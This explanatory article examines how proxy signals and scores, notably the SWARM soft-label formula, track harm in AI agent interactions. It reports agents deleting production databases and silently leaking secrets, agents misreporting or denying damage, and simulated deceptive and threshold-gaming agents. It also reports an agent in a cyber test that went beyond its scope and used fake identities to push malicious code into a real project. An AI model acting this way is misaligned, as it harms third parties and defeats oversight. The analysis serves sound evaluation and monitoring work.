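# Proxy signals for interaction quality in AI agent systems and their reliability as stand-ins for harm

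## What is observed when AI agents work, and why harm must be inferred

The records of an AI agent's work rarely show whether the work helped or harmed anyone, so operators use proxy signals that they can measure from those records, such as the number of failed commands or a customer's thank-you. Operators and researchers combine these signals into scores, which they use to select runs for human review, restrict agents and train them. How much to trust the scores depends on how closely the signals track harm, which varies considerably from signal to signal.

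An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next call. A coding agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times in one session (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*).

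### A database migration

Suppose a grocery delivery company keeps 40,000 customer records on an old database server. An engineer asks a coding agent to move them to a new server and switch the old one off. The agent inspects the old tables, writes a migration script and runs it. The run stops on a badly formatted date. The agent edits the script, and the second run finishes. A test comparing row counts passes, with 40,000 rows in each database. The agent submits the script as a pull request (a proposed change to the company's code), and a colleague approves and merges it. The agent shuts down the old server and reports that the migration is complete. The engineer thanks it.

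The script has left out the column that marked 300 customers who had asked the company not to share their addresses, and no test checks for it. Four months later the company sends its customer list, including those 300 addresses, to an advertising partner. Some of those customers had good reasons for keeping their address private, and none of them finds out how the advertiser got their address.

The example is invented, but agents do take on such jobs, and some have gone wrong far more visibly. In February 2026, a coding agent working on an infrastructure migration for the online community DataTalks.Club deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, records the event. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports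 that the data was restored a day later from a snapshot that the cloud provider's support staff held internally.

An interaction is one bounded piece of work, here everything from the engineer's request to the agent's closing report. The engineer is the counterparty, the party the agent deals with directly. A counterparty can also be another agent, such as one that manages the company's servers and assigns jobs. The 300 customers are third parties, and the record contains nothing about what they think or suffer.

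A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, its tool calls and the responses to them. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, divide each step into the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took and what the environment returned, and they argue that many failures are visible only at this level. An agent fixing a reported software fault often needs more than 40 steps, and the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. Even a complete trajectory is distinct from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

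A verifier is whatever accepts or rejects the agent's output or action, such as a test, a rule, another model or a person. The migration had two, the row count and the colleague who approved the pull request. What a verifier can catch depends on what it can read. *Veritas* (2026), a study of automatically written verifiers, uses τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service jobs, and gives the verifier the messages and the database before and after. A verifier with that much information could have caught the migration's missing column, but the row count only compared two numbers.

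### What the records contain

Inferring user satisfaction from behaviour predates AI agents. Search engines have long used reformulated queries, time spent on a page and abandoned sessions as stand-ins for whether users found what they wanted, and researchers on spoken dialogue systems built automatic quality indicators from features of the conversation. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) traces this history and points out that agents add a second layer, made up of tool calls and their results, so an agent can stay fluent and friendly in the conversation while failing badly in its tool calls.

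The observables fall into groups by where they come from.

| Source | Observable | In the migration | When it becomes available | What it costs to collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Corrections, rephrasing, repeated requests | None | At the user's next message | Almost nothing by phrase matching; a model call for subtler cases |
| Conversation | Thanks, "that worked" | One thank-you | At the user's next message, if there is one | As above |
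| Conversation | Leaving: asking for a human, abandoning the session | None | At the end of the session, if the operator can tell where that is | Little |
| Conversation | Ratings | None | At the end or later | Little to store, but few users give them |
| Execution record | Failed tool calls | One | At once | Almost nothing |
| Execution record | Loops and retries | One rerun | During the run | Almost nothing |
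| Checkers | Rejections by tests or rules | None | Seconds to minutes after the output | Work to write and maintain the test; running it is cheap |
| Checkers | Misuse flags on tool calls | None | Just before or after the call | Work to write the rules; review of unclear cases |
| Checkers | Verdicts of a judge model or human reviewer | Approved | Seconds for a model, hours or days for a person | A model call, or expert time |
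| Later outcomes | Merge of the proposed change | Merged | Hours to weeks | Little, apart from linking the change to the interaction |
| Later outcomes | Reverts, surviving code | No revert | Days to months | Tracing lines of code back to the interaction |
| Later outcomes | Complaints, incident reports | None | Days to years, or never | Staff time to investigate and trace the cause |

Chen and colleagues compute the conversation and execution signals with fixed rules and no model calls, so an operator can run them on every interaction. They group signals of rate limits, outages and overfull context windows separately, because these reflect the surrounding service more than the agent's decisions. They stress that their signals describe interactions and don't measure quality, since the same terse reply may suit an expert and annoy a beginner.

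Conversation signals are more often negative than positive. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) cites earlier work in which signs of dissatisfaction appeared about twice as often as explicit signs of satisfaction. Its own list of signals includes a thumbs-down, a failed tool call, and users restating a request, correcting the agent or writing "never mind". A user who writes nothing is hard to classify, because they may be content or may have given up.

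Having a capable model read each trajectory gives more detail but takes time. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a reasoning model mark each of 151,837 interactions between users and a coding agent for up to 24 features, such as misunderstood intent or insufficient testing. This took about 17 seconds per interaction, so the whole set would take some 700 hours if processed one at a time. A small model they trained for the same task took about one second per interaction.

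Later outcomes are the signals closest to consequences, but they are also the scarcest. In the same data, only 6 percent of interactions had a known merge result and 4 percent had a value for code survival, the share of the agent's code that remains in the final merged change. Even these labels are ambiguous, because several interactions may contribute to one pull request and users often push their own fixes before merging. Wang and colleagues describe real-world feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy.

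Judging by the table, the migration was a good interaction. It had one failed call and one rerun, as many successful jobs do, and everything else was in order. A reviewer ranking a hundred trajectories would probably put it near the top, and the available evidence would justify that.

### Why harm is seldom among the observables

Some harm is visible at once. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Everyone noticed because bookings stopped working. Those affected included rental customers who had no part in the interaction. TechRound reported from the founder's account that customers arrived to collect cars and staff could not match them with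 a booking. If only a few bookings had been lost, customers would have complained to the rental desk, and somebody would have had to trace the complaints through two companies to one tool call.

Harm can also occur long after the records end. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models database tasks with hidden hazards and measured what the models destroyed. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under the databases' default settings, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. That loss harms no one until someone needs the backup. User ratings can also miss delayed harm, though over a shorter period, because a user may rate the work before discovering a bug.

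People sometimes never notice that an agent has harmed them. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and analysed the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where the user's awareness was known, 83 percent noticed immediately, 10 percent noticed later and 8 percent stayed unaware, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. Security researchers reported the cases where the user stayed unaware. The true share of unaware users across all agents is likely higher than 8 percent, because a public report exists only where somebody noticed something. In 42 percent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets, where a colleague reviewing the project's code would have no reason to look.

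The agent's own account does not reliably reveal harm. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68 percent of the reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20 percent of damaging trials, mostly because it ran out of turns first. Of the accounts the agents did write, at least 4 percent missed or denied the damaging change. The models in these experiments were small, and stronger ones may report better, but an operator would still need an independent way to find out about damage.

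Public catalogues of incidents are subject to the same filter. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) makes it visible by coding realized harm separately from demonstrated capability and recording how each event came to light. It codes a crafted email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data as demonstrated capability only, because no one documented harm to a customer. This coding is correct, and it leaves open whether any customer was harmed.

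Finally, serious harm may be too rare to find by sampling. If one interaction in 1,000 causes harm, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing a case. For a 95 percent chance, the reviewer must read about 3,000, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. These estimates assume that the reviewer recognises harm on sight.

For these reasons, researchers estimate harm. For example, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that every interaction is either beneficial or harmful. Nobody can observe which it is in deployment, so they infer it from five observables.

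### Measuring how well a signal finds harm

Suppose a hosting company's agents carry out 10,000 migrations, and the company flags every one in which the agent had to rerun its script more than once. Investigators later determine correctly whether each migration did harm, and find that 100 did.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 990 (false positives) | 1,070 |
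| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a harmless case that the flag marks as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the flag catches, which here is 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which here is 80 out of 1,070, or about 7 percent.

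Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a judge that flags every run has perfect recall. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a judge model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the judge's recall was 34 to 76 percent. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was identical to that of the clean run. Its recall was therefore the rate at which it flagged clean runs. When the same model was told to check each step, it caught every fault of those four kinds and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

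Many signals are scores with no natural cut-off, such as the number of steps in a run. The usual measure for these is AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the score ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC also applies to the yes-or-no flag above. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless migration, only the harmful one is flagged 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9), and both or neither are flagged 26 percent of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.72 + 0.13 = 0.85.

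The flag has an AUC of 0.85 but a precision of only 7 percent, because precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all interactions that are harmful, and AUC does not. If 1,000 of 10,000 migrations were harmful, the same flag's precision would be 47 percent. If only ten were harmful, its precision would be below 1 percent.

Real signals are often weaker than this invented one. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well simple measures detect silent failures, runs in which the agent misses the goal but raises no error. Failure is not the same as harm, but it is easier to label. Across 660 simulated customer-service runs, the number of steps had an AUC of 0.72 and transcript length had an AUC of 0.64. Transcript length scored 0.74 on airline tasks but only 0.46 on retail tasks, where failing runs were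 slightly shorter than successful ones. An operator who learned from airline tasks to suspect long runs would therefore do slightly worse than chance on retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that where failures are rare, such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it.

All these measures require someone to fill in the columns of the count table, which is the hard part in deployment. A company that investigates every flagged migration can fill in the top row and calculate precision. To calculate recall, it must also find the 20 misses among the 8,930 unflagged migrations, about one in 450. To count the migration with the missing database column as a miss, an investigator would have to know that the old database had one more column than the new one, but the agent has already switched off the old server.

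## A quality score built from five observables

SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is a simulation framework in which software agents propose work to one another and accept or refuse it. Aiersilan and Savitt built it to study how rules such as taxes, audits and temporary bans affect a whole population of agents. To do that, they needed to score the quality of each interaction. In April 2026 they published the full scoring method with every coefficient, so readers can calculate what score an interaction would get and see why.

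### From five observables to one probability

The five observables are progress on the task, the number of times the work was redone, the number of verifier rejections, the number of tool-misuse flags, and the change in the counterparty's engagement. Rejections and misuse flags share a term, which leaves four terms in the raw score v:

v = 0.4 × progress + 0.2 × rework term + 0.2 × verifier term + 0.2 × engagement

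- Progress runs from −1 to 1.
- The rework term is 2(0.3ⁿ) − 1, where n is the number of reworks. It equals 1 with no rework, −0.4 after one and −0.82 after two, and then creeps towards −1.
- The verifier term is the average of two numbers: 2(0.4ⁿ) − 1, where n counts rejections, and 2(0.5ⁿ) − 1, where n counts misuse flags. It equals 1 when both counts are zero.
- Engagement is the change in how engaged the counterparty is, from −1 to 1.

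The powers make the first mishap the expensive one. One rework takes 0.28 off v, and a second takes off only another 0.08.

A logistic function (an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid) then turns v into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A raw score of 0 gives p = 0.5. The 2 in the exponent sets how steep the curve is, and a larger number would push p closer to 0 or 1. p is a soft label, the probability that the interaction was beneficial, used instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

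Aiersilan and Savitt give progress double weight because they regard it as the only directly measured outcome, and so that one noisy penalty can't make a productive interaction score badly. Rework and rejections are indirect signs that something went wrong, and engagement is a noisy social signal. These three get equal weight because the authors had no domain-specific data that would justify favouring one.

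This is a sensible way to choose weights without data, but it has a consequence that the authors do not discuss. The rework and verifier terms both start at their maximum, so a record with no rework, rejections or flags adds 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 to v, as much as completing the task perfectly. Progress is directly measured only in the simulation, where the program draws it from a distribution set for each type of agent. In a real log, a person or an automated system has to judge it.

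### Four interactions worked by hand

| Interaction | Progress | Rework | Verifier | Engagement | v | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success (progress 0.8, engagement 0.2) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| The same, with one rework and one rejection | 0.32 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| No progress, engagement 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

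The first two rows look reasonable, but the third does not. An interaction in which nothing happens scores 0.69, slightly more than a job that reached the same result as the clean success after a verifier sent it back once. An idle agent has no rework and no rejections, and zero counts get full marks whether a verifier passed the work or no one checked it.

An outright failure that goes unchecked also scores surprisingly well. If progress is −1, the lowest possible value, engagement is unchanged and there are no recorded rework, rejections or flags, then v is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 and p is exactly 0.5.

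Changing the steepness would not help, because the problem is already in v. Raising it from 2 to 5 would increase the idle interaction's score to 0.88. A better fix would be to record "not checked" separately from "checked and passed", and to set the two penalty terms to 0 when nobody checked. The idle interaction would then score 0.5, a reasonable score when nothing is known about quality, and the fourth row would drop from 0.76 to 0.59.

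The fourth row closely resembles SWARM's deceptive agents, which Aiersilan and Savitt define as producing high engagement and little rework while creating no real value, with progress near 0. Under the default weights, a deceptive agent scores 0.76 and can outrank honest and opportunistic agents that do some of the work. An honest agent makes progress of about 0.8, but it scores 0.72 if it has to redo its work once and engagement rises by 0.2. An opportunistic agent, whose typical interaction has progress of 0.4 and one rework, scores 0.64 if engagement doesn't change.

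The database migration described earlier, which exposed 300 customers' addresses, would also score well. Assuming full progress, no rejections and an engagement of 0.2 for the engineer's thank-you, it scores 0.84, or 0.75 if the agent's rerun of its own script counts as rework.

### Toxicity, the quality gap and the range of p

SWARM uses these labels to measure a whole population. The toxicity rate is the average of 1 − p over all accepted interactions, which Aiersilan and Savitt interpret as expected harmfulness. The quality gap is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones. A negative gap indicates what economists call adverse selection, in which worse goods enter a market and better ones stay out. In the standard example, owners of sound used cars refuse to sell at the price buyers will pay for a car of unknown quality.

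Faults in p carry over to both measures. If a population accepted only deceptive interactions scoring 0.76 and rejected only honest ones scoring 0.72, the quality gap would be +0.04, which SWARM would classify as acceptable filtering.

They also share its limited range. Since v lies between −1 and 1, p cannot go below 1/(1 + e²), about 0.12, or above 0.88. Even a population of flawless interactions, each with full progress, a clean record and maximum engagement, therefore has a toxicity of 0.12. Taken literally, that means 12 harmful interactions in every 100. In the earlier example of a hosting company, 1 percent of migrations did harm, which is a lower rate than SWARM's formula can produce.

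According to SWARM's project page, *System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent Systems*, toxicity above 0.3 means serious problems. An interaction in which nothing happens contributes 0.31, so a population of completely idle agents would cross that threshold. A population of busy, harmful agents might cross it too, and an operator could not tell the two apart from the toxicity figure alone.

The floor also reveals an error in the paper. Aiersilan and Savitt report the average p of honest and adversarial agents under three sets of weights to check that the choice of weights matters little.

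| Weights (progress, rework, verifier, engagement) | Honest agents | Adversarial agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.681 | 0.150 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 (default) | 0.742 | 0.098 |
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.865 | 0.034 |

The figures 0.098 and 0.034 are impossible under the published formula. Each set of weights adds up to 1, so v cannot fall below −1, and with a steepness of 2 no interaction, and therefore no average, can score less than 0.119. The first figure would take a steepness of at least 2.2 and the second more than 3.3, but the authors give 2.0 for all their set-ups. The honest agents' 0.865 is too high, because with average progress of 0.8, a clean record and the greatest possible engagement, they could average at most 0.843.

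The numbers must have come from some other calculation. The paper's conclusion that honest agents outrank adversarial ones under any of these weights is probably still right, because adversarial agents have negative progress and many rejections, but this is an easy test. The table leaves out deceptive agents, whose ranking does depend on the weights. Under the default weights, the deceptive agent in the fourth worked case scores 0.76 and the honest agent with one rework scores 0.72. With a weight of 0.8 on progress, the deceptive agent scores 0.59 and the honest agent 0.80.

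### What the simulations found

Aiersilan and Savitt ran seven scenarios with five to ten agents each, mixing honest, opportunistic, deceptive, adversarial and other scripted types. They repeated each scenario with five random seeds, and every run lasted 20 epochs of 15 steps. The scenarios differ in their rules, which include a tax on each exchange, a circuit breaker that freezes an agent whose running toxicity passes a threshold, random audits that penalise violations, and reputation decay between epochs.

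For their main result, the authors compare a baseline without these rules to "strict governance", which has a 10 percent tax, a freeze threshold of 0.35, audits of a quarter of interactions and fast reputation decay. Toxicity was 0.300 in both. Welfare, the total of the agents' payoffs, fell 40 percent, from 181.38 to 108.50. The authors conclude that strict rules greatly reduced welfare without improving safety.

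The comparison does not support that, because the scenarios differed in more than their rules. The baseline had three honest agents, one opportunistic agent and one deceptive agent. The strict scenario added another opportunistic agent and an adversarial one, and it used different payoffs for good and bad outcomes. The rules may have worked if they held toxicity at 0.300 in a worse population.

The paper's follow-up runs give a cleaner comparison because they keep the strict scenario fixed and change one rule at a time.

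| Freeze threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.21 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.88 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 146.99 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 146.99 |

The last two rows are identical, presumably because no agent ever became toxic enough to reach either threshold. A threshold of 0.35, by contrast, lowered measured toxicity from 0.327 to 0.300 but reduced welfare by 26 percent. Whether that trade-off is worth making depends on how bad the harm is. The tax looks worse, because raising it from zero to 30 percent cut welfare from 136 to 72, and toxicity rose slightly, from 0.294 to 0.313. Auditing more often made almost no difference to toxicity.

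Welfare needs to be interpreted as carefully as toxicity. In the baseline, a beneficial interaction gives the two agents 2 units between them, while a harmful one loses them 1 and does 2 units of harm to everyone else. SWARM calculates agents' payoffs by expected value, so an interaction in which nothing happens earns them 0.69 × 2 − 0.31 × 1 = 1.07 units, compared with 1.46 for a clean success. Idle agents would therefore produce almost three quarters as much welfare as successful ones.

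Welfare includes the harm to everyone else only if the agents have to pay for it, and the authors mention such a charge for just one of the seven scenarios. SWARM's project page reports that populations with only 20 percent honest agents reach 55 percent higher welfare than entirely honest ones, and attributes this to how the measure accounts for harm to others. The advantage disappears once agents pay for at least half of that harm.

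Another set of runs varied this charge from nothing to the full expected harm. Welfare fell from 262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150 in every run. The authors observe that their scripted agents cannot change their behaviour in response to the charge. The straight-line fall in welfare, 33 units for each additional tenth of the harm charged, confirms this. Each run applied a larger charge to the same interactions, so the runs give no information about how agents that can adapt would respond. In a companion experiment with an acceptance threshold that adjusted over time, measured toxicity fell by 34 percent and welfare recovered.

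In one scenario with four honest and four adversarial agents, the system collapsed, and interactions stopped after an early phase of exploitation. The scenario's toxicity was 0.308, barely above the baseline's 0.300, because toxicity is averaged over accepted interactions, so it excludes epochs that had none.

### Why the runs cannot test the proxy

In SWARM, an agent's type determines its signals, the signals determine p, and p determines the payoffs, the toxicity rate and which agents the circuit breaker freezes. The simulation has no separate measure of harm to compare with p, so every toxicity figure in the paper would be the same even if p had no relation to real harm. A finding such as "strict governance left toxicity unchanged" therefore describes only the score.

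Although the simulations give no reason to trust a given score, they can still show how a rule behaves once someone has decided to trust it. For example, they can show that a freeze threshold can be too tight as well as too loose.

An experiment with real language models suggests how the score can go wrong. Aiersilan and Savitt ran 54 episodes with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older Anthropic models, to see whether hostile system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a task) would make them behave worse. None of the 19 statistical comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Agents explicitly instructed to be safe scored slightly higher on toxicity than the others, though the difference may be noise. They attribute it to the automatic scorer, which gave these agents lower marks for cooperation because they used cautious language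 about monitoring. If they are right, agents lost marks for sounding careful, and an operator who restricted the agents with the highest toxicity scores would have restricted some of the safest ones first.

The first limitation Aiersilan and Savitt list is "uncalibrated proxy mapping". They call the conversion from signals to probability "a stark simplification" and write that a real application would need calibration against a large set of human-labelled cases. Yet elsewhere in the paper they describe the same curve as calibrated, as does SWARM's download page. Readers who see only that page will take 0.82 for a measured probability, when it is the output of a formula whose weights and steepness Aiersilan and Savitt chose by judgement.

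### The case for soft labels

The argument for using probabilities doesn't depend on this particular formula. Suppose an evaluator is 60 percent confident that an interaction was beneficial. A binary label records it as safe and discards the other 40 percent. That may not matter for one interaction, but across 1,000 such interactions the binary labels record no harmful cases, while the evaluator's confidence implies 400. A second reason, from Aiersilan and Savitt, is that once a pass mark becomes the target, agents can learn to clear it while getting worse at everything it doesn't cover.

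Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79 percent) relied mainly or entirely on binary pass-or-fail rates. They agree that this hides differences between cases. But they also object to calling an uncalibrated figure a probability, and they warn that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm. Both objections apply to SWARM. Its figure of 400 harmful cases depends on the 60 percent score being calibrated. If only one in 20 interactions with that score is harmful, the true number is 50, and the soft label has overstated the harm eightfold.

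A soft label also leaves out how bad the harm was. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity. SWARM uses a single harm figure for each scenario, so a leaked home address and a misnamed file would count the same if they had the same p.

Aiersilan and Savitt offer two simulations as evidence that soft labels detect what binary labels miss. In the first, three "threshold dancers" adjust their behaviour to stay just on the permitted side of the freeze threshold. This scenario had the highest welfare of the seven (354.80) and a toxicity of 0.353, and the system met the paper's success criteria in none of its five runs. Aiersilan and Savitt take this as proof that binary thresholds are exploitable. However, the freeze threshold is a cut-off on running toxicity, which SWARM computes from soft labels. The dancers exploited an all-or-nothing response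 to a continuous score, so using a probability does not by itself protect against them. A response that grows with the score would help. It is also unclear how close the agents came to the threshold, because the paper describes their toxicity of about 0.35 as just under it but lists the threshold for this scenario as 0.80.

The second simulation, a companion case study, gives a better reason to use a graded score. A self-optimising agent cut its costs by 98 percent over 579 interactions and 20 epochs while the quality of its work declined. It kept passing the binary checks, which were acceptance rate and benchmark pass rate. Four continuous measures each detected the decline independently: the trend in toxicity, the quality gap, the variance in quality and the shift in the distribution of scores. A pass rate stays flat as long as the work meets the threshold, so a graded score would plausibly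 react sooner in practice too. But the decline has to show up in one of the five observables, so an agent that cut costs by skipping a check that nobody recorded would keep its score of 0.82.

Outside SWARM, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained language models against the same safety judge, using either its probability or a yes-or-no verdict derived from it as the reward. Harmful output that the judge confidently rated as safe increased in both runs with the yes-or-no reward and decreased in all 11 runs with the probability. Even before training, however, the judge had confidently rated as safe 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful.

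## Harm, failure and dissatisfaction, and what makes an observable a valid stand-in

SWARM's raw score adds together signals of three different things. Progress and verifier rejections mostly concern whether the agent did the task, while engagement concerns whether the counterparty was pleased. Only the misuse flags bear at all directly on whether anyone was harmed, and the flags and rejections together carry a fifth of the weight.

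Failure, displeasure and harm often occur together, but they should be measured separately because each has its own test. An agent that fails to book a flight, for example, annoys the customer and may also leave them stranded. A task has failed if the result doesn't match the request, which anyone who has both can check. Displeasure is the user's reaction, and a user may dislike a slow tool or a correct answer. Harm is a setback to someone's interests, whether or not that person made the request or ever learns what happened. An airline's agent that rightly refuses a refund has done its task, displeased the customer and harmed nobody. Users also sometimes approve of conversations that may be harming them.

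Operators need to distinguish harm, failure and dissatisfaction because each calls for a different response. A failed task may need a more capable model, and a displeased user may need a better explanation. Harm may require stopping the agent and repairing the damage, often for someone who has never heard of the operator. A drop in the average score from 0.75 to 0.70 doesn't show which response is needed.

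### Worse off than what?

Counting harms requires deciding whose interests matter, how long to wait for effects, and what to compare the outcome with. The interests may be the user's, those of third parties such as the 300 customers in the database migration, or society's. Harm to society is easy to overlook because it may consist of many setbacks that are each too small to notice. For example, a fake product review harms each reader very little, and a labeller who reads only the interaction that produced it might well judge that interaction acceptable.

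How long a labeller waits before closing a case also affects how much harm is recorded. The customers' addresses reached the advertiser four months after the migration. A labeller who stops after 90 days would record no harm, while one who waits six months would record harm to 300 people. A fair comparison of two agents requires at least the same waiting period for both.

The hardest part of defining harm is the comparison. The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition, and they use a medical example to show why outcome statistics can't replace it. Half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment A cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment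 B cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Both treatments have an 80 percent survival rate, but treatment A kills nobody, while one in ten patients on treatment B is killed by it and would have lived untreated.

Agents can differ in the same way. Suppose two coding agents each complete 80 percent of their database migrations. One leaves the old database unchanged when it fails, while the other corrupts the data. A score based on success rates would be the same for both.

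Richens and colleagues also prove that the expected gain from an action, compared with a default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. If treatment A saves 30 patients in 100 and harms none, while treatment B saves 40 and harms 10, both have a net gain of 30. A decision-maker who looks only at net gain will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

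The main difficulty with the counterfactual account is that nobody observes what would have happened otherwise, and some alternatives give absurd answers. Suppose that, without the agent, a hurried engineer would have written the migration script by hand and left out the same column. The 300 customers would have lost their privacy either way, so on this account the agent did not harm them. Philosophers call this the problem of preemption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, discuss a well-known example in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him.

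They reply with a definition of causation that allows some of the actual facts to stay fixed while the suspected cause changes. The cannonball did not kill Batman. With that fact fixed and the heart attack removed, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. They also add a default, a level of welfare the person could expect. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is below the default and worse than the outcome it is contrasted with. For the 300 customers, the natural default is that their addresses stay private, as they had asked. The engineer's script never ran, and we can hold that fact fixed, so the agent harmed the customers whatever the engineer would have done.

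This solution requires somebody to choose the default. Beckers and colleagues accept that, and give the example of a waiter who receives no tip. He gets less than he can expect if he works in the United States, but not if he works in a country where diners rarely tip. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what the two sides of a dispute disagree about.

The list of alternatives also matters. In another example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a worse collision, injuring its driver, Bob. If the only alternative was to carry on and crash, the car harmed Bob but spared him a worse collision, and the manufacturer can defend the decision. If the car could have alerted Bob, and he would have steered clear, that defence fails. The same question arises when an agent shuts down a server to stop a data leak but could have asked the engineer first.

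When labelling a single interaction, a better default is to compare it with what the affected person could reasonably expect than with how the agent's previous version or a typical human contractor performs. An agent that leaks data half as often as contractors do looks harmless by comparison with them, but the people whose data it leaked would probably disagree. The comparison with contractors is still useful for deciding whether to use the agent.

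Richens and colleagues define harm by comparison with a default action, not a default level of welfare, and Beckers and colleagues object to this. A doctor may prescribe the standard drug and trigger a rare allergic reaction. If prescribing that drug is the default action, the doctor has by definition done no harm. The same would be true of an agent that destroys a customer's files by running its company's standard clean-up script.

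### Four cases

A task can succeed or fail, with or without harm. The table gives a version of the database migration for each combination, with its score under SWARM's default formula.

| Case | What happens | Engineer's reaction | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without harm | The agent copies every column, including the privacy markers | Thanks | 0.84 |
| Success with harm to outsiders | The script omits the privacy markers, and 300 addresses leak four months later | Thanks | 0.84 |
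| Harmless failure | After two reworks and one rejection, the agent gives up and leaves the old server running | Annoyance | 0.41 |
| Harmful failure | The agent deletes the old database before copying it, and no check flags the deletion | Anger | 0.40 |

These figures assume progress of 1 and engagement of 0.2 for both successes, progress of 0 and engagement of −0.5 for the harmless failure, and −1 on both measures for the harmful failure. The score separates success from failure but barely changes with harm. A harmful success scores more than twice as high as a harmless failure, and an agent that gives up safely scores almost the same as one that fails and destroys the data. A misuse flag for the deletion would lower the harmful failure's score only to 0.35.

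The address leak counts as a success only under the checks that somebody ran, since a stricter test would have counted the missing column as a failure. But agents can also harm outsiders as a means of completing a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered such an attempt in July 2026, after it had challenged several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left them access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the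 model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

If the attack had worked and led the agent to the data, a scorer that checked only for the data would have recorded a success. The attack would also have harmed the maintainer and anyone who installed the software. AISI learned of the attempt when its security team noticed unusual network traffic, not from the challenge's results.

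AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so this is a near miss. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, warns that people tend to call an act harmful because they think it wrong, and that mistake would be easy to make here. The maintainer lost some time dealing with people who didn't exist, which is a small setback on the counterfactual account, although Hanna allows for a version that counts only setbacks above a minimum size. An operator should record such an attempt separately from realised harm, because counting it as harm would overstate the damage and leaving it out would discard a clear warning about the agent.

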